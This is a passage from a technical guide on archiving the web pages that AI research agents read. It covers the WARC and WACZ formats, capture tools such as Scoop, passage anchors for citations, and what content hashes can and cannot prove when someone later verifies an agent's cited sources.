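Many differences in what visitors see have innocent causes. The transit company might show 2.40 to residents who log in and 2.60 to everyone else. It might also send foreign visitors an English page that its staff update less often, and an agent running in a data centre abroad would get that page. Companies also test new page designs on a random share of visitors. OpenAI's browser Atlas can use the accounts its user is logged in to, as SPLX points out, so it may read pages that nobody else can open in the same form. Both Anthropic and OpenAI let developers set a location for searches, which can change the results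 an agent chooses from.

An operator can look for such differences by immediately fetching the page again with an ordinary browser on another network. If the two copies show the same fare, cloaking is a less likely explanation for a later mismatch, but if they differ, the cause could still be a regional price, a login or a design test rather than cloaking. Recording the country, language and login status of each request would help a checker repeat the visit under the same conditions and narrow down the cause.

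## How is a page captured and stored?

Operators can store snapshots in WARC, the format that libraries and web archives already use. A WARC file holds the request for a page and the server's response. The format has no dedicated fields for what an agent's tools do next, such as extracting the text and truncating it, so the operator has to add that information.

### What a WARC file contains

A WARC file is a series of records. Each record has a header, which lists facts such as the date and the address, and a block, which holds the content. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO) published the current edition of the standard, *Information and documentation — WARC file format* (ISO 28500:2017), in 2017 and confirmed it in 2023.

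ISO's draft of 2016, which is free to read, defines eight record types. An operator would mostly need five:

- A request record holds the message that the fetching program sent to the server.
- A response record holds the server's full answer, including the status code and the page.
- A metadata record describes another record, for example by giving the time the fetch took.
- A conversion record holds a different version of content from an earlier record. Archives typically use it when a file format becomes obsolete and they convert the file to a newer one.
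- A revisit record notes that a program requested a page again and found it unchanged.

The remaining types describe a whole file (warcinfo), hold a document without the server's headers (resource), or continue a record that is too large for one file (continuation).

Suppose the transit company's server puts the single fare directly into the page, without scripts. A response record for the agent's visit on 3 March might look like the one below. The identifier and the digest (the standard's word for a hash) are invented and shortened. The notes after the arrows are not part of the file.

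```
WARC/1.1
WARC-Type: response                             ← the server's answer
WARC-Target-URI: https://transit.example/fares  ← address requested
WARC-Date: 2026-03-03T09:14:07Z                 ← start of the capture, in UTC
WARC-Record-ID: <urn:uuid:6f0c...>              ← unique name of this record
WARC-Payload-Digest: sha256:9b41...             ← hash of the page alone
Content-Type: application/http;msgtype=response
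Content-Length: 88                              ← bytes in the block below

HTTP/1.1 200 OK
Content-Type: text/html

<tr><td>Single ticket</td><td>2.40</td></tr>
```

The payload digest covers only the last line, which represents the whole page. Another field, WARC-Block-Digest, can hold a hash of the page and the server's headers together. Both fields are optional, and ISO recommends no particular hash function. The standard has no provision for storing certificates, the files a server uses to identify itself on an encrypted connection, so an operator that wants to keep them needs its own method.

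If the agent fetches the page again on 10 March and receives an identical file, the operator can write a revisit record instead of storing the page twice. This record gives the new date and the digest, and should also point to the record of 3 March. ISO defines a second kind of revisit record for when the server returns "304 Not Modified" and sends no page. That record is weaker evidence, because the operator's software had no new copy to compare and relied on the server's 304 response to conclude that nothing had changed. If the model received any text on that visit, it came from a stored copy.

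A revisit record without page text is of little use once the earlier record it refers to is gone. An operator that deletes old snapshots on a schedule therefore has to keep any record that a later revisit record depends on.

### Four ways to capture a page

The version of the fares page in which a script fills an empty cell with 2.40 shows how the capture methods differ.

The simplest method is to save the HTTP response. A program requests the address, receives one file and stores it. Hantke, Snyder and colleagues (2025) note in *Web Execution Bundles*, a paper about tools for measuring the web, that hundreds of copies of curl, a common fetching program, can run on the computing resources Chrome needs for one page. But the stored file has an empty cell where a person would see the price, and Hantke and colleagues consider such captures a poor guide to what people experience on the web. However,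 if an agent's tool fetches pages in the same way, the file contains everything the tool received.

A second method uses a proxy, a program that passes messages between a browser and the website and copies them on the way. The browser requests the page through the proxy, runs the script, and then requests the price file through the proxy. The operator gets two response records, one with the empty cell and one with 2.40. Neither record contains the line "Single ticket 2.40", so a checker has to work out how the two combine.

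Software inside the browser can record the same traffic and also save the page as it stands after the scripts have run. Hoardy-Web, an extension for personal archives, saves requests and responses in the background while its user browses. Libraries and journalists use ArchiveWeb.page and Browsertrix, two browser-based tools from the open-source project Webrecorder. According to Walsh (2024), Webrecorder's tools can capture material behind logins and scroll through pages automatically. An earlier tool, also called Webrecorder, recorded a person's own visit to a page. Klein (2019) describes its captures as very faithful, provided that the person interacts with all the essential parts. For example, if a fare loads only when somebody opens a menu, the capture will lack the fare unless the person opens that menu.

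If a research agent works through a browser, its operator can record each page in this way during the agent's own visit.

The fourth method is to save a screenshot or a PDF. Either can show where the price appears in the table and whether the company has crossed it out, but neither contains the server's messages or text that the page hides from view. Goel, Zhu and colleagues (2022) point out in *Jawa* that archives which keep only the final state of a page lose its interactive parts. Screenshots of the same page can also differ between loads, as Zhu (2026) notes, so a difference doesn't prove that the cited text changed.

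| Method | Price loaded by a script | Page behind a login | Content that loads on scrolling |
|---|---|---|---|
| HTTP response | Missing, unless the program also requests the price file | Only if the request includes login data | Missing |
| Proxy | In a separate record | If the browser is logged in | If somebody or a script scrolls |
| Inside the browser | In a separate record, and in the saved page | If the browser is logged in | If somebody or a script scrolls |
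| Screenshot or PDF | Visible, if the script has finished | If the browser is logged in | Only if it loaded before the capture |

A snapshot of a page behind a login may contain a cookie that could let anyone who obtains it use the account while the cookie is still valid. The sample request record in ISO's draft, for example, includes a session cookie, which a website uses to recognise a returning visitor. An operator can remove cookies before sharing the file, but should note the change in a metadata record.

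### Scoop, a capture tool built for evidence

The Harvard Library Innovation Lab, which runs Perma.cc, developed Scoop, an open-source program that captures web pages using a browser, a proxy and optional screenshots. The lab's *Witnessing the web is hard* (2023) explains that the developers wanted to record exchanges with the website without altering them, because any change might weaken a capture as evidence.

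A capture runs in roughly this order:

1. Scoop starts a fresh copy of the browser Chromium and a proxy that intercepts its traffic.
2. The browser loads the page, runs its scripts, scrolls down and plays any media.
3. The proxy stores each exchange as the server sent it. Scoop can also keep faulty or duplicate headers that do not fit into a WARC file.
4. Scoop adds what the lab calls attachments. By default these include a screenshot, the certificates and a provenance summary, which lists the settings and describes the computer and network that Scoop used. A PDF is optional.
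5. Scoop writes everything to a file, which the operator can have signed.

The lab keeps attachments separate from the main capture because some of them come from other programs. For example, a separate program collects the certificates without using the proxy, so a certificate in the file does not by itself show that the stored page came over the same connection.

A 2024 copy of Scoop's documentation gives default limits of 60 seconds and about 210 MB per capture, not counting attachments. At the time, Scoop could not use a browser profile that was already logged in. Harvard Library Innovation Lab says this was for security, because passwords or access tokens might end up in the captured exchanges.

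The main difficulty with using Scoop for an agent is that Scoop makes its own visit to the page, so its capture may differ from what the agent read. One solution would be to run Scoop first and give the model text extracted from that capture, so that the text and the stored page come from the same visit. The agent would then have to wait for a full browser capture of each page, which could take up to a minute under the default limits.

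### Packing captures into a WACZ file

Scoop's default output is a WACZ file, a ZIP archive that contains WARC files along with what a reader needs to open them. Webrecorder announced the format in January 2021, according to the Library of Congress' *Sustainability of Digital Formats*. A WACZ file has four main parts:

- the WARC files themselves
- an index for finding an address in them
- a list of pages with their addresses and capture times, and optionally their titles and extracted text
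- a manifest that gives the name, size and hash of each file in the package

Another file can hold a hash of the manifest. This hash covers the whole package, because changing any file would change its hash in the manifest, which would change the manifest's own hash.

An operator could attach a WACZ file to a report or put it on an ordinary web server. A browser-based viewer can load one page from a large WACZ file without downloading the rest. Webrecorder describes its WACZ specification as a draft with no official standing. This poses limited risk to an operator, because the captures inside are ordinary WARC files, an ISO standard format that other software can read.

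### Why an archived page can look different

To display a stored page, an archive sends the page's files to the reader's browser, which runs the scripts again. Archivists call this replay. The result can differ from what visitors originally saw, and can combine content from different dates.

*Right HTML, Wrong JSON* (Weigle, Nelson and colleagues, 2023) shows that archived copies of CNN's homepage can combine a page from one time with content from another. From April 2015, the homepage used scripts to load most of its content from separate files. The Internet Archive's standard crawler does not run scripts, so it missed those files when it saved the page. On replay, the Wayback Machine filled the gaps with the copies of those files saved closest in time, whether earlier or later.

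In almost 15,000 archived CNN homepages from April 2015 to July 2016, the page and the content below its main story came from dates more than two days apart, with a largest gap of 90 days. In a sample of 600 copies from a similar period, 45 opened with the same headline, "Fear is not strength", although the archive had saved them over nearly ten months. CNN did not show the date prominently on its homepage, so a reader was unlikely to notice.

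The same thing could happen to the fares page. Suppose an archive saved the page on 3 March without its price file, and its nearest copy of that file dates from 5 April. On replay, the 3 March copy would show 2.60, and an agent that had correctly read 2.40 would seem to be wrong. Browser-based capture largely prevents this by saving the page and its price file together. Weigle and colleagues note that browser-based capture is much slower than the standard crawler. Speed matters less to an operator, though, because an operator saves far fewer pages than the Internet Archive does.

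Replay can also fail when every file is in the archive. An archive has to edit a page's code so that the browser requests files from the archive instead of the original website, and some of these edits break scripts. *Detecting and Diagnosing Errors in Serving Archived Web Pages* (Zhu, Sun and Madhyastha, 2026) describes a tool that compares how scripts run during capture and during replay. Fixing errors the tool found in the most widely used archival system reduced the share of archived pages that replayed incorrectly from 15% to 9%.

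Other failures come from the scripts themselves. WS-DL's *Paper Summary* (2025), a post on a web archiving research blog, describes an advertisement whose script put a random value in a file's address. On replay, the script produced a new value, so the browser requested an address the archive had never saved. A script's behavior may also depend on the time or the browser. Since 2015, Chromium has blocked insecure scripts on secure pages, according to Hantke and colleagues, so an older page may lose content in a current browser even though the archive has it.

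If replay gives a surprising result, a checker should therefore look at the stored records and their dates. In the fares example, the price file from the agent's visit would show what the site sent, even if the replayed page had an empty cell. The text the model received is even easier to check because it needs no replay.

### What an agent's record should add

ISO's draft predates today's research agents and doesn't cover them, but it lets developers define new fields. It also requires WARC software to ignore fields it doesn't recognise, so an operator can add information without making the files unreadable to others. The table shows how an agent's record could fit into the format.

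| What to record | Why a checker needs it | Where it could go | Practice or proposal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Request and server's answer | To see what the fetching program received | Request and response records | Established practice |
| Text the model received | To see whether the agent misreported it | Conversion record linked to the response | Existing record type, proposed use |
| Name and version of the extractor | To repeat the extraction | Metadata record | Proposal |
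| Truncation limit | To see whether the tool cut off relevant text | WARC-Truncated field for the cut, metadata record for the limit | Existing field, proposed addition |
| Tool call identifier | To connect the page with a step in the agent's log | Metadata record | Proposal |
| Whether the page came from a cache, and the date of the cached copy | To separate when the site sent the page from when the model received it | Metadata record | Proposal |

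The agent's software gives each use of a tool a label, called a tool call identifier. If the report also stores this identifier with each citation, a checker can go from a sentence to the text it cites. If two subagents read the same page with different length limits, the operator can keep one response record and link two conversion records to it, each with its own identifier.

For the fares page, the conversion record might be:

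```
WARC/1.1
WARC-Type: conversion
WARC-Target-URI: https://transit.example/fares
WARC-Date: 2026-03-03T09:14:08Z
WARC-Record-ID: <urn:uuid:c27d...>
WARC-Refers-To: <urn:uuid:6f0c...>
Content-Type: text/plain
Content-Length: 18

Single ticket 2.40
```

The WARC-Refers-To line names the response record from which the text came. A metadata record attached to this conversion record could then contain:

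```
extractor: example-extractor 2.3.1
character-limit: 20000
tool-call-id: call_0417
from-cache: no
```

These four field names are invented. Operators would have to agree on common names before one program could check records from several operators. ISO recommends discussing new fields with the International Internet Preservation Consortium (IIPC), a group of libraries and archives that helped develop WARC. The IIPC's public issue list includes a 2019 proposal for two fields that would name the software and the command used for a conversion. These fields could record an extractor and its settings, but the proposal was still on the list in a 2024 copy.

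Using a conversion record for the model's text departs slightly from the standard, because ISO defines a conversion as the result of an archival process, while the agent's tool extracts text for a model to read. The link back to the original page is still useful, particularly if the operator runs its own cache. If the cache stored a page on 20 February and the agent read it on 3 March, the response record has the February date and the conversion record has the March date, so a checker can see both.

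Operators that rent a fetching tool often receive text without the server's response. They should not make up a response record for it. A resource record is more suitable, because archives may also use it for other material from a capture. ISO's rules require a resource record with an ordinary web address to contain the file that the server returned, so the operator would give the text its own identifier and put the page's address in a metadata record. If the provider does not say whether the text came from a cache, the cache field should read "unknown", because the operator has no basis for writing "no".

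A WACZ package can also hold this information. Its page list can include extracted text, but that text may come from the archiving software's own extractor, and a checker could mistake it for what the model read. It is safer to keep the text the model read in its own WARC record, where the manifest's hashes also cover it.

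## How can a citation point to the exact passage?

A passage anchor is data that locates the cited words inside a stored page. It can be the passage's start and end character positions, a short quotation, its place in the page's structure, or text added to the link. Different changes to a page break different kinds of anchor, so it is best for an operator to save a quotation and its character positions, along with the exact text they came from.

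### Why a link to the page is not enough

A reader who follows an ordinary link still has to find the sentence that supports the claim. Anthropic estimates that an average web page has about 10 kB of content, or somewhat under 2,000 words, and a large documentation page about 100 kB. The browser's search function makes it easy to find a fare, but it often can't find a passage that the answer paraphrases. In Anthropic's sample response, artificial intelligence will "transform" healthcare, but the source has "revolutionize", so a search for "transform" would miss the passage.

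A link can also leave it unclear which sentences of the report it covers. The program in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) treats a link at the end of a passage as the source for every earlier sentence that has no link of its own in that passage, because models often cite that way.

Researchers had 14 models write reports with links, fetched the cited pages again and used a language model to judge each claim against its page. For the 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, at least 94% of links worked and at least 80% led to a page on the right topic. But the share of claims judged to be supported was only 39% to 77%, depending on the model. When the researchers raised the limit on tool calls from 2 to 150, that share fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6.

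Some of these failures may be the judge's errors. It gave a score of zero whether the page contradicted the claim, lacked it or left the judge uncertain, so a claim whose supporting sentence the judge missed scored the same as an invented one. A citation could also fail because the page had changed since the agent read it. The topic test used only the 5,000 characters of each page, about half of an average page by Anthropic's estimate. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 research questions the paper describes, because the paper reports rates such as 83.3% and 16.7%, which no whole number of successes out of 130 gives.

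Onweller and colleagues tested whether the cited page supported the claim, but not whether a model could point to the right passage. Passage anchors and snapshots could have helped them tell a model's mistake from a changed page or an overlooked sentence.

### Four ways to mark a passage

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets web standards, has one for attaching notes to parts of web pages, the Web Annotation Data Model. Its anchors, which it calls selectors, work for citations as well. Suppose the text that the agent's tool extracted from the fares page on 3 March has three lines:

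```
Fares
Single ticket 2.40
Day ticket 6.80
```

The most compact anchor is a pair of character positions. W3C counts from 0 and includes the character at the start position but not the one at the end position. "Fares" and the line break after it take up positions 0 to 5, so the second line runs from 6 to 24. W3C calls this anchor "very brittle" because any insertion or deletion earlier in the text changes the passage's position.

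Positions can also fail when the page has not changed. Another extraction program might mark headings and table cells with symbols:

```
# Fares
| Single ticket | 2.40 |
```

Here positions 6 to 24 contain the last letter of "Fares" and the words "Single ticket", but no price. Even with identical text, two programs can count positions differently. W3C requires programs to count code points, the numbered characters of the Unicode standard. A bus emoji is one code point, but JavaScript's usual length count treats it as two units, so adding one to the heading would shift every later position by one.

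A quotation anchor stores the cited words with some of the text before and after them. Udell's *notes for an annotation sdk* (2021) shows one for the words "illustrative examples" on a test page. It stores 32 characters after the quotation, and the text it stores before the quotation starts with a stray "n" from the preceding line. Context of a fixed length can therefore include text from a neighbouring part of the page, so an unrelated edit there may alter the context.

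An exact search for a quotation fails if a single quoted character has changed. A very short quotation may match in several places, as "2.40" alone would also match a child's day ticket at that price. If the context does not settle which passage is meant, W3C recommends that software treat all the matching passages as matches. Unlike a position, a quotation makes sense to a reader who hasn't opened the page.

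An anchor can instead describe where the passage sits in the page's structure. In XPath, a notation for doing this, the single fare might be `/html/body/table/tbody/tr[1]/td[2]`, the second cell in the first row of the table. A new row above it or a redesign would break this anchor. W3C also warns that browsers may add elements that a page leaves out. A common one is `tbody`, which encloses a table's rows, so a path that a program worked out from the server's file may fail in a browser. The path doesn't work on the extracted text, which has no cells, so the operator has to keep the HTML.

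A text fragment puts the quotation into the link itself, and the browser highlights the words when the page opens:

```
https://transit.example/fares#:~:text=Single%20ticket-,2.40
```

The code `%20` stands for a space. The hyphen after "ticket" marks "Single ticket" as context, so the browser highlights only the price. Chrome has supported text fragments since February 2020, Safari since October 2022 and Firefox since October 2024, according to WebDX's *Scroll to text fragment*.

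The rules are in WICG's *URL Fragment Text Directives*, a draft by a community group that develops ideas for the web. A browser highlights the first match and ignores differences in case and accents. A link can also mark a long passage by its first and last words, but these have to be distinctive. In an example from web.dev's *Boldly link where no one has linked before*, a link with two words at each end worked, but with only one the highlight stopped too early because the closing word also appeared earlier in the passage.

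WICG therefore recommends quoting the whole passage if it is shorter than 300 characters, and adding context only when necessary. If a link uses a section heading as context and the website later puts an "[edit]" button beside its headings, the link no longer matches. The bus fare still needs context, because a price alone is too likely to appear more than once on the page.

### The same anchors on a changed page

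On 1 April the company raises the single fare and adds a notice above the table. The live page now gives this text:

```
Fares
New prices from 1 April
Single ticket 2.60
Day ticket 6.80
```

| Anchor | Result on the snapshot of 3 March | Result on the live page |
|---|---|---|
| Characters 6 to 24 | "Single ticket 2.40" | "New prices from 1" |
| Exact quotation | "Single ticket 2.40" | No match |
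| First row, second cell | "2.40", in the saved HTML | "2.60" |
| Text fragment | "2.40", if a browser displays the saved page | No highlight |

When the quotation fails to match, the reader at least knows that something is different. The positions lead to the wrong words without any warning, and the path to the table cell leads to a price that the agent never saw. A program that uses positions or a path should compare the result with a stored quotation.

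If a text fragment has no match, the browser ignores it and opens the page at the top, according to nodejs.cn's *Text fragments*, a copy of a guide for web developers. WICG suggests that browsers could tell the reader when there is no match, since this is a sign that the page has changed. Browsers also don't search inside frames (pages embedded in other pages), so a text fragment in a link to an archive won't highlight anything if the archive displays its copies in a frame.

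W3C's standard lets an anchor include a date and a link to a stored copy, and recommends adding such information to character positions. A full anchor for the bus fare could look like this, with an invented address for the copy:

```json
{
  "source": "https://transit.example/fares",
  "state": {
    "type": "TimeState",
    "sourceDate": "2026-03-03T09:14:07Z",
    "cached": "https://snapshots.example/fares-0303.txt"
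  },
  "selector": [
    { "type": "TextQuoteSelector",
      "exact": "Single ticket 2.40",
      "prefix": "Fares\n",
      "suffix": "\nDay ticket 6.80" },
    { "type": "TextPositionSelector",
      "start": 6, "end": 24 }
  ]
}
```

The characters `\n` stand for a line break. The link under "cached" leads to the extracted text rather than the HTML file, because the positions count characters in the extracted text.

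### Finding a passage after an edit

An exact search is enough to find the cited passage in an unaltered snapshot. If the search fails, the operator probably has the wrong text or text extracted by a different program. Approximate matching is useful on the live page, where it can show a reader what has happened to the passage.

Hypothesis, a tool for writing notes on web pages, has to solve this problem whenever a page changes under its users' notes. The developer csillag (2013), in *Fuzzy Anchoring*, describes a method that saves a structural path, character positions and a quotation with 32 characters of context on each side. The program then tries four steps in order. On the changed fares page they would go as follows:

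1. **Follow the structural path and compare the text.** The path still leads to the row for single tickets, but the row now has 2.60, so the comparison with the saved quotation fails.
2. **Use the character positions and compare the text.** Positions 6 to 24 contain "New prices from 1", so this fails too.
3. **Search for the context.** The program looks for text similar to the saved prefix and suffix, each near its expected position, and compares whatever lies between them with the quotation. Even if it finds both "Fares" and "Day ticket 6.80", there are now 42 characters between them instead of 18, which is too great a difference for any sensible limit.
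4. **Search for the quotation alone.** The closest text is "Single ticket 2.60". The program accepts it if the difference is within a set threshold.

A common measure of how much two texts differ is edit distance, the smallest number of single-character insertions, deletions or replacements needed to turn one into the other. The table compares the 18-character line "Single ticket 2.40" with three possible new versions of it.

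| New text | Edit distance | Share of the quotation's length | Same price? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single ticket: 2.40 | 1 | 6% | Yes |
| Single ticket 2.60 | 1 | 6% | No |
| Single fare 2.40 | 5 | 28% | Yes |

A threshold of 10% would accept the wrong price and reject the correct price with new wording. A threshold of 30% would accept all three versions. No threshold can accept both correct versions and reject the wrong one, because edit distance gives a changed digit no more weight than an added colon.

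If the threshold is a percentage, a longer quotation makes it more likely that a changed price will be accepted as a match. "2.40" and "2.60" differ in one character out of four, so a 10% limit would reject the match. Adding "Single ticket" before the price brings the difference below 10%, so the match is accepted. But an anchor needs those words to find the right price.

A checking program can avoid the error by using approximate matching only to find the passage. It should then require numbers, dates, names and words such as "not" to match exactly, and show the reader both versions if they don't. For the bus fare, it could report that the snapshot has 2.40 and the live page now has 2.60.

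If a website deletes the whole paragraph, even the smartest algorithm cannot find the passage, according to Hypothesis' *Showing Orphaned Annotations*. Hypothesis calls notes whose passage can no longer be found "orphans", and DiRoberts (2025), in *Stay Connected to Every Annotation with Unanchored Annotations*, expects that most regular users have come across one. An orphaned citation does much less harm if the operator has a snapshot of the page, because the anchor still works in the snapshot.

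### What the providers' citations point to

Anthropic's fetch tool can produce a passage anchor, provided the developer turns citations on. The tool's response attaches a record to the part of the answer that relies on the source. For the bus fare, the record might be:

```json
{
  "type": "char_location",
  "document_index": 0,
  "document_title": "Fares",
  "start_char_index": 6,
  "end_char_index": 24,
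  "cited_text": "Single ticket 2.40"
}
```

The two positions are measured in characters from the start of the text that the tool extracted, which is in the same response. If the operator saves that text, a program can take the characters between the two positions and compare them with `cited_text`. Without the saved text, the positions are unreliable, because another extraction of the same page may put the fare somewhere else. A reader could still read the quotation, but could not check it or see the text around it.

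This record has no web address or retrieval time. Both are in the fetch result, and `document_index` shows which document the record refers to. An operator that saves only the answer and its citations could therefore be left with only a title to identify a quotation's source. The Claude 4.6-era edition of Anthropic's guide also does not explain which text the positions refer to when Claude has filtered the page with its own program. An operator that uses filtering should test this before relying on the positions.

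OpenAI's sample citation also includes two positions, but they refer to characters in the agent's answer, not in the cited page. Suppose the answer is "A single ticket costs 2.40 euros." The positions 0 and 33 would mark this sentence as the claim the link belongs to. Somebody who applied them to the stored page by mistake would get the heading, the single fare and half of the line about day tickets, which might look like a loosely chosen passage.

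Google Cloud's documented metadata does not mark the passage a citation refers to. Anthropic's search tool provides a short quotation, but the page text is encrypted, so an operator cannot look up the quotation in it.

Operators that run their own fetching program can make anchors with any model. They can ask the model to supply a short quotation with each claim and then have a program search the stored text for it. If the program finds the quotation, it records the positions. If not, the model has misquoted the page or taken the words from elsewhere, and the program can ask for another quotation or drop the citation. This check confirms only that the words are in the text. (Whether they support the claim is a separate question.)

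### PDFs, tables and claims without a single passage

PDF files have fixed pages, so a page number and a quotation usually make a good anchor. W3C also allows an anchor to mark a rectangle on a page, which helps with scans and diagrams that contain no searchable text. The page number should count from the start of the file, because the number printed on an article's first page may be 412. Quotations are less reliable in PDFs than on web pages, because a program extracting the text may mix up two columns or keep the hyphen in a word split across lines, as in "tick-et".

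Anthropic's fetch tool returns a PDF without the extracted text, so an operator cannot check character positions against the response.

The meaning of a number in a table depends on its row and column. Suppose the fares page had one column for adults and another for children, and the extracted line was "Single ticket 2.40 1.20". Quoting this line would not show which price is for adults. In a long table, the column headings could be hundreds of characters away, outside a context of 32 characters. The operator would need to anchor the headings too, and perhaps a note that gives the currency. W3C's standard can mark a range of neighbouring cells by their structural paths, but if the company later swaps the columns, the path for the adult fare will lead to the child fare.

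Some claims rest on several passages. An agent might write that a day ticket saves money from the third trip, because three single tickets cost 7.20 and a day ticket costs 6.80. This claim needs an anchor for each price, and a note of the calculation would help. The operator should store the anchors as separate citations, because several selectors in one W3C citation are supposed to mark the same passage, and software has to pick one if they differ. A text fragment link can highlight several passages, but only on the same page. If the prices came from two pages, the claim would need two snapshots.

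A claim that something is absent has no passage to quote. If an agent reports that the fares page doesn't mention a student discount, the best anchor is the whole stored text, here positions 0 to 40. The operator can add the words that the agent or a program searched for, such as "student", "discount" and "reduced", so that a reader can repeat the search and try other words. The record still shows only that the text the agent received didn't mention a discount, because the tool may have cut the text short or dropped an image that listed student fares.

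## Is a hash enough, or must the text be kept?

A reader can use a hash to check whether a copy found later matches the page the agent read, but cannot recover the page from the hash. Often nobody else has saved an identical file, so an operator that wants its citations to be checkable has to keep the text. Storing the text of every cited page costs roughly $20 to $60 a year for a million reports. Full captures with images and scripts cost several hundred times as much.

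### What a hash-only log can prove

A hash-only log records the address, time and content hash of each page, but none of its text. The entry for the fares page might be:

```
address  https://transit.example/fares
fetched  2026-03-03T09:14:07Z
sha256   9b41...
```

Suppose a passengers' association saved the page that same morning and sends its file to the reader in May. If the file's hash matches the one in the log, the agent's software received the same file. Libraries and archives use the same test. The *2017 Fixity Survey Report* from NDSA, an American digital preservation alliance, describes it as a relatively straightforward way to show that a file has not changed. The reader has to trust that nobody has altered the log entry, but doesn't have to trust the association.

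The log takes up very little space, and the operator can give outsiders copies without handing over anyone's web pages. Aturban, Alam and colleagues (2019) suggest something similar for web archives in *Archive Assisted Archival Fixity Verification Framework*. They object that hashes, when available at all, come from the same archive as the pages, and they propose publishing the hashes in other archives as well.

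Now suppose that nobody saved the page. In May the reader downloads the live page, which now has the new fare and the notice about it, and gets a different hash. The reader can't tell from the two hashes which words changed. The hashes would also differ if the page had shown 2.60 all along and the company had only added the notice. The company may have kept its old page, but it has no particular reason to look for it.

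The reader could try to rebuild the old page by changing 2.60 back to 2.40, deleting the notice and computing the hash again. A match would show that the rebuilt page is the same as the one the agent read, but the reader would have to restore every character of the HTML, including parts that no visitor sees. If the company has also renamed one of the page's scripts, the attempt fails.

A hash-only log works best for files that many people hold in identical copies, such as a published PDF or a dataset, but few ordinary web pages are kept that way.

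### Why an honest copy may not match

Two people who request the same page at the same moment can receive different files. The fares page might contain these lines:

```html
<meta name="session" content="k3Vq81">
<tr><td>Single ticket</td><td>2.40</td></tr>
<p>Page generated at 09:14:07</p>
<img src="/ads/summer-sale.png">
```

The first line holds a session value that differs for each visitor. The third line gives the time, and the fourth holds an advertisement that the server picks for each visit. A second visitor would see the same fare but receive a file with a different hash.

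Compression causes mismatches too. Servers often compress a page before sending it, and the compressed file has a different hash from the unpacked one. The Internet Archive's published hashes can differ for two copies of identical content because its crawlers request different kinds of compression. Operators should therefore log whether they hashed the page before or after unpacking it.

A match is thus very strong evidence that two files are the same, while a mismatch is weak evidence that anything important has changed.

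### An experiment with 16,627 archived pages

A reader without a copy would probably turn to a public web archive. Aturban, Klein and colleagues (2023), in *Hashes are not suitable to verify fixity of the public archived web*, tested whether an archived page gives the same hash each time it loads. They loaded 16,627 archived pages from 17 public archives 39 times each between November 2017 and January 2019, using a version of Chrome that runs without a window.

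For each visit, a program combined the hashes of the main page and all its embedded files, on average 42 per page, into one value. This value also covered the files' addresses, the servers' status codes and some of the headers. The researchers left out the banners that archives add, and where an archive offered the original text files, they used those instead of the versions it edits for display. An archived page is supposed to stay fixed, so all 39 values should have been the same.

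| Result over 39 visits | Pages | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Same hash every time | 1,920 | 11.5% |
| Between 2 and 38 different hashes | 12,037 | 72.4% |
| Different hash every time | 2,670 | 16.1% |

About 40% of the pages had already given a second hash by the second visit, a day or two after the first.

Most of the causes were harmless. A script on a page of the US Fish and Wildlife Service picked one of three header pictures at random. In another case, the Internet Archive lacked an image and fetched it from the live web when the researchers requested it, so the test itself changed the page. Perma.cc used an outside service that disguised email addresses differently on each visit, and archive.is kept switching between its own domain names in the links. A stable hash also doesn't show that a copy is good, since the largest group of stable pages came from WebCite, which saved hardly any scripts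 and displayed many pages poorly as a result.

Aturban and colleagues tested pages as an archive displays them, and they state that ordinary hashing works for stored files, including WARC and WACZ. Their results therefore don't apply to hashes in general, though the paper's title may suggest they do. An operator that keeps its own snapshots can hash them without difficulty. The results are a problem for an operator that keeps only hashes and relies on a public archive for the page, because most archives don't let outsiders download the stored files.

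The experiment also used a strict definition of change, which included failed connections and identical pictures that the archive delivered from a different address. The 88% figure therefore overstates how often the words on a page changed, which the researchers did not measure separately. In a looser test on the Internet Archive's pages, they compared only the contents of the files and still found many new versions at each visit.

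In 2018 the American television host Joy-Ann Reid claimed that someone had tampered with old posts on her blog or with the Internet Archive's copies. The archive denied that anyone had hacked its copies. Aturban and colleagues argue that an independent check would have made a stronger case than the denial alone. Given their results, though, an outsider who had hashed the posts as the archive displayed them could easily have found a mismatch even if nobody had altered them.

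### Hashing the extracted text

Since most of these differences lie outside the readable text, an operator could extract the text first and hash only that. In WARChain, a research project that Aturban and colleagues describe, an archive extracts the text of each HTML page with a common software library and stores a hash of that text in a blockchain, a shared ledger that is hard to alter. They call this and similar projects proofs of concept. Their own experiment did not include hashes of extracted text, so it did not measure how much more stable these are.

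On the fares page, extraction would remove the session value and the advertisement but leave "Page generated at 09:14:07", so the hashes would still differ. An operator could remove the time by deleting all digits, but then the page would have the same hash whether the fare was 2.40 or 2.60. Deleting only times of day would be safer on this page, but on a timetable it would delete the content.

Extraction alone can also hide a real difference. Suppose the company crosses out its old price when it introduces a new one:

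```html
<td><s>2.40</s> 2.60</td>
<td>2.40 <s>2.60</s></td>
```

In the first line the valid price is 2.60 and in the second it is 2.40. A simple extractor produces "2.40 2.60" for both, so two pages with opposite meanings get the same hash.

To check a hash of the extracted text, someone who finds an old copy of the page also has to run the same version of the extractor with the same settings, because a newer version might treat table cells differently. It is best to log two hashes, one of the server's file and one of the exact text the model received, along with the extractor's name and version. If only the second matches, the checker knows that the two files differ but produce the same text.

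### Guessing the text behind a hash

Anyone can check a guess at the hashed text by hashing the guess and comparing the results, even though nobody can run a hash function backwards. Suppose a log contains the hash of the line "Single ticket 2.40", and an outsider knows everything except the price. An ordinary computer can try all 1,000 prices from 0.00 to 9.99 in a fraction of a second. If the line also included an unknown day-ticket price, there would be a million combinations, and trying them all would take perhaps a second.

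Recovering a text from its hash does no harm if the text is a public fare. But an agent may also read pages behind a login, and a line such as "Application status: rejected" has only a few likely alternatives. An operator that deletes the page and keeps its hash may believe the content is gone, when a stranger with the hash could recover it in moments by trying each alternative. Whether such a hash counts as personal data is a legal question. The risk is greatest for short texts and for pages built from a known template. It is negligible for long, unpredictable pages, although an outsider who already has a public page can still hash it to find out whether the agent read it.

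A secret random value prevents guessing. The operator generates, say, 16 random bytes for each page, puts them in front of the text and hashes the two together. An outsider would also have to guess the random value, which has about 3.4 × 10³⁸ possibilities. Trying them all at a trillion guesses a second would take around 10¹⁹ years. Each page needs its own value, because if the whole log shared one, revealing it for one page would expose all the others to guessing.

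The operator still can't pass off a different text as the original later, since finding another text and random value with the same hash is as impractical as before. But the random value removes the main advantage of a hash-only log, that anyone with a copy of the page can check it against the log. The passengers' association couldn't check its file until the operator released the random value, and an operator that had misreported the fare might falsely claim to have lost it. An operator can avoid this problem by giving the random values to an outside party, or by adding them only to pages that aren't public.

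### A design that keeps the pages

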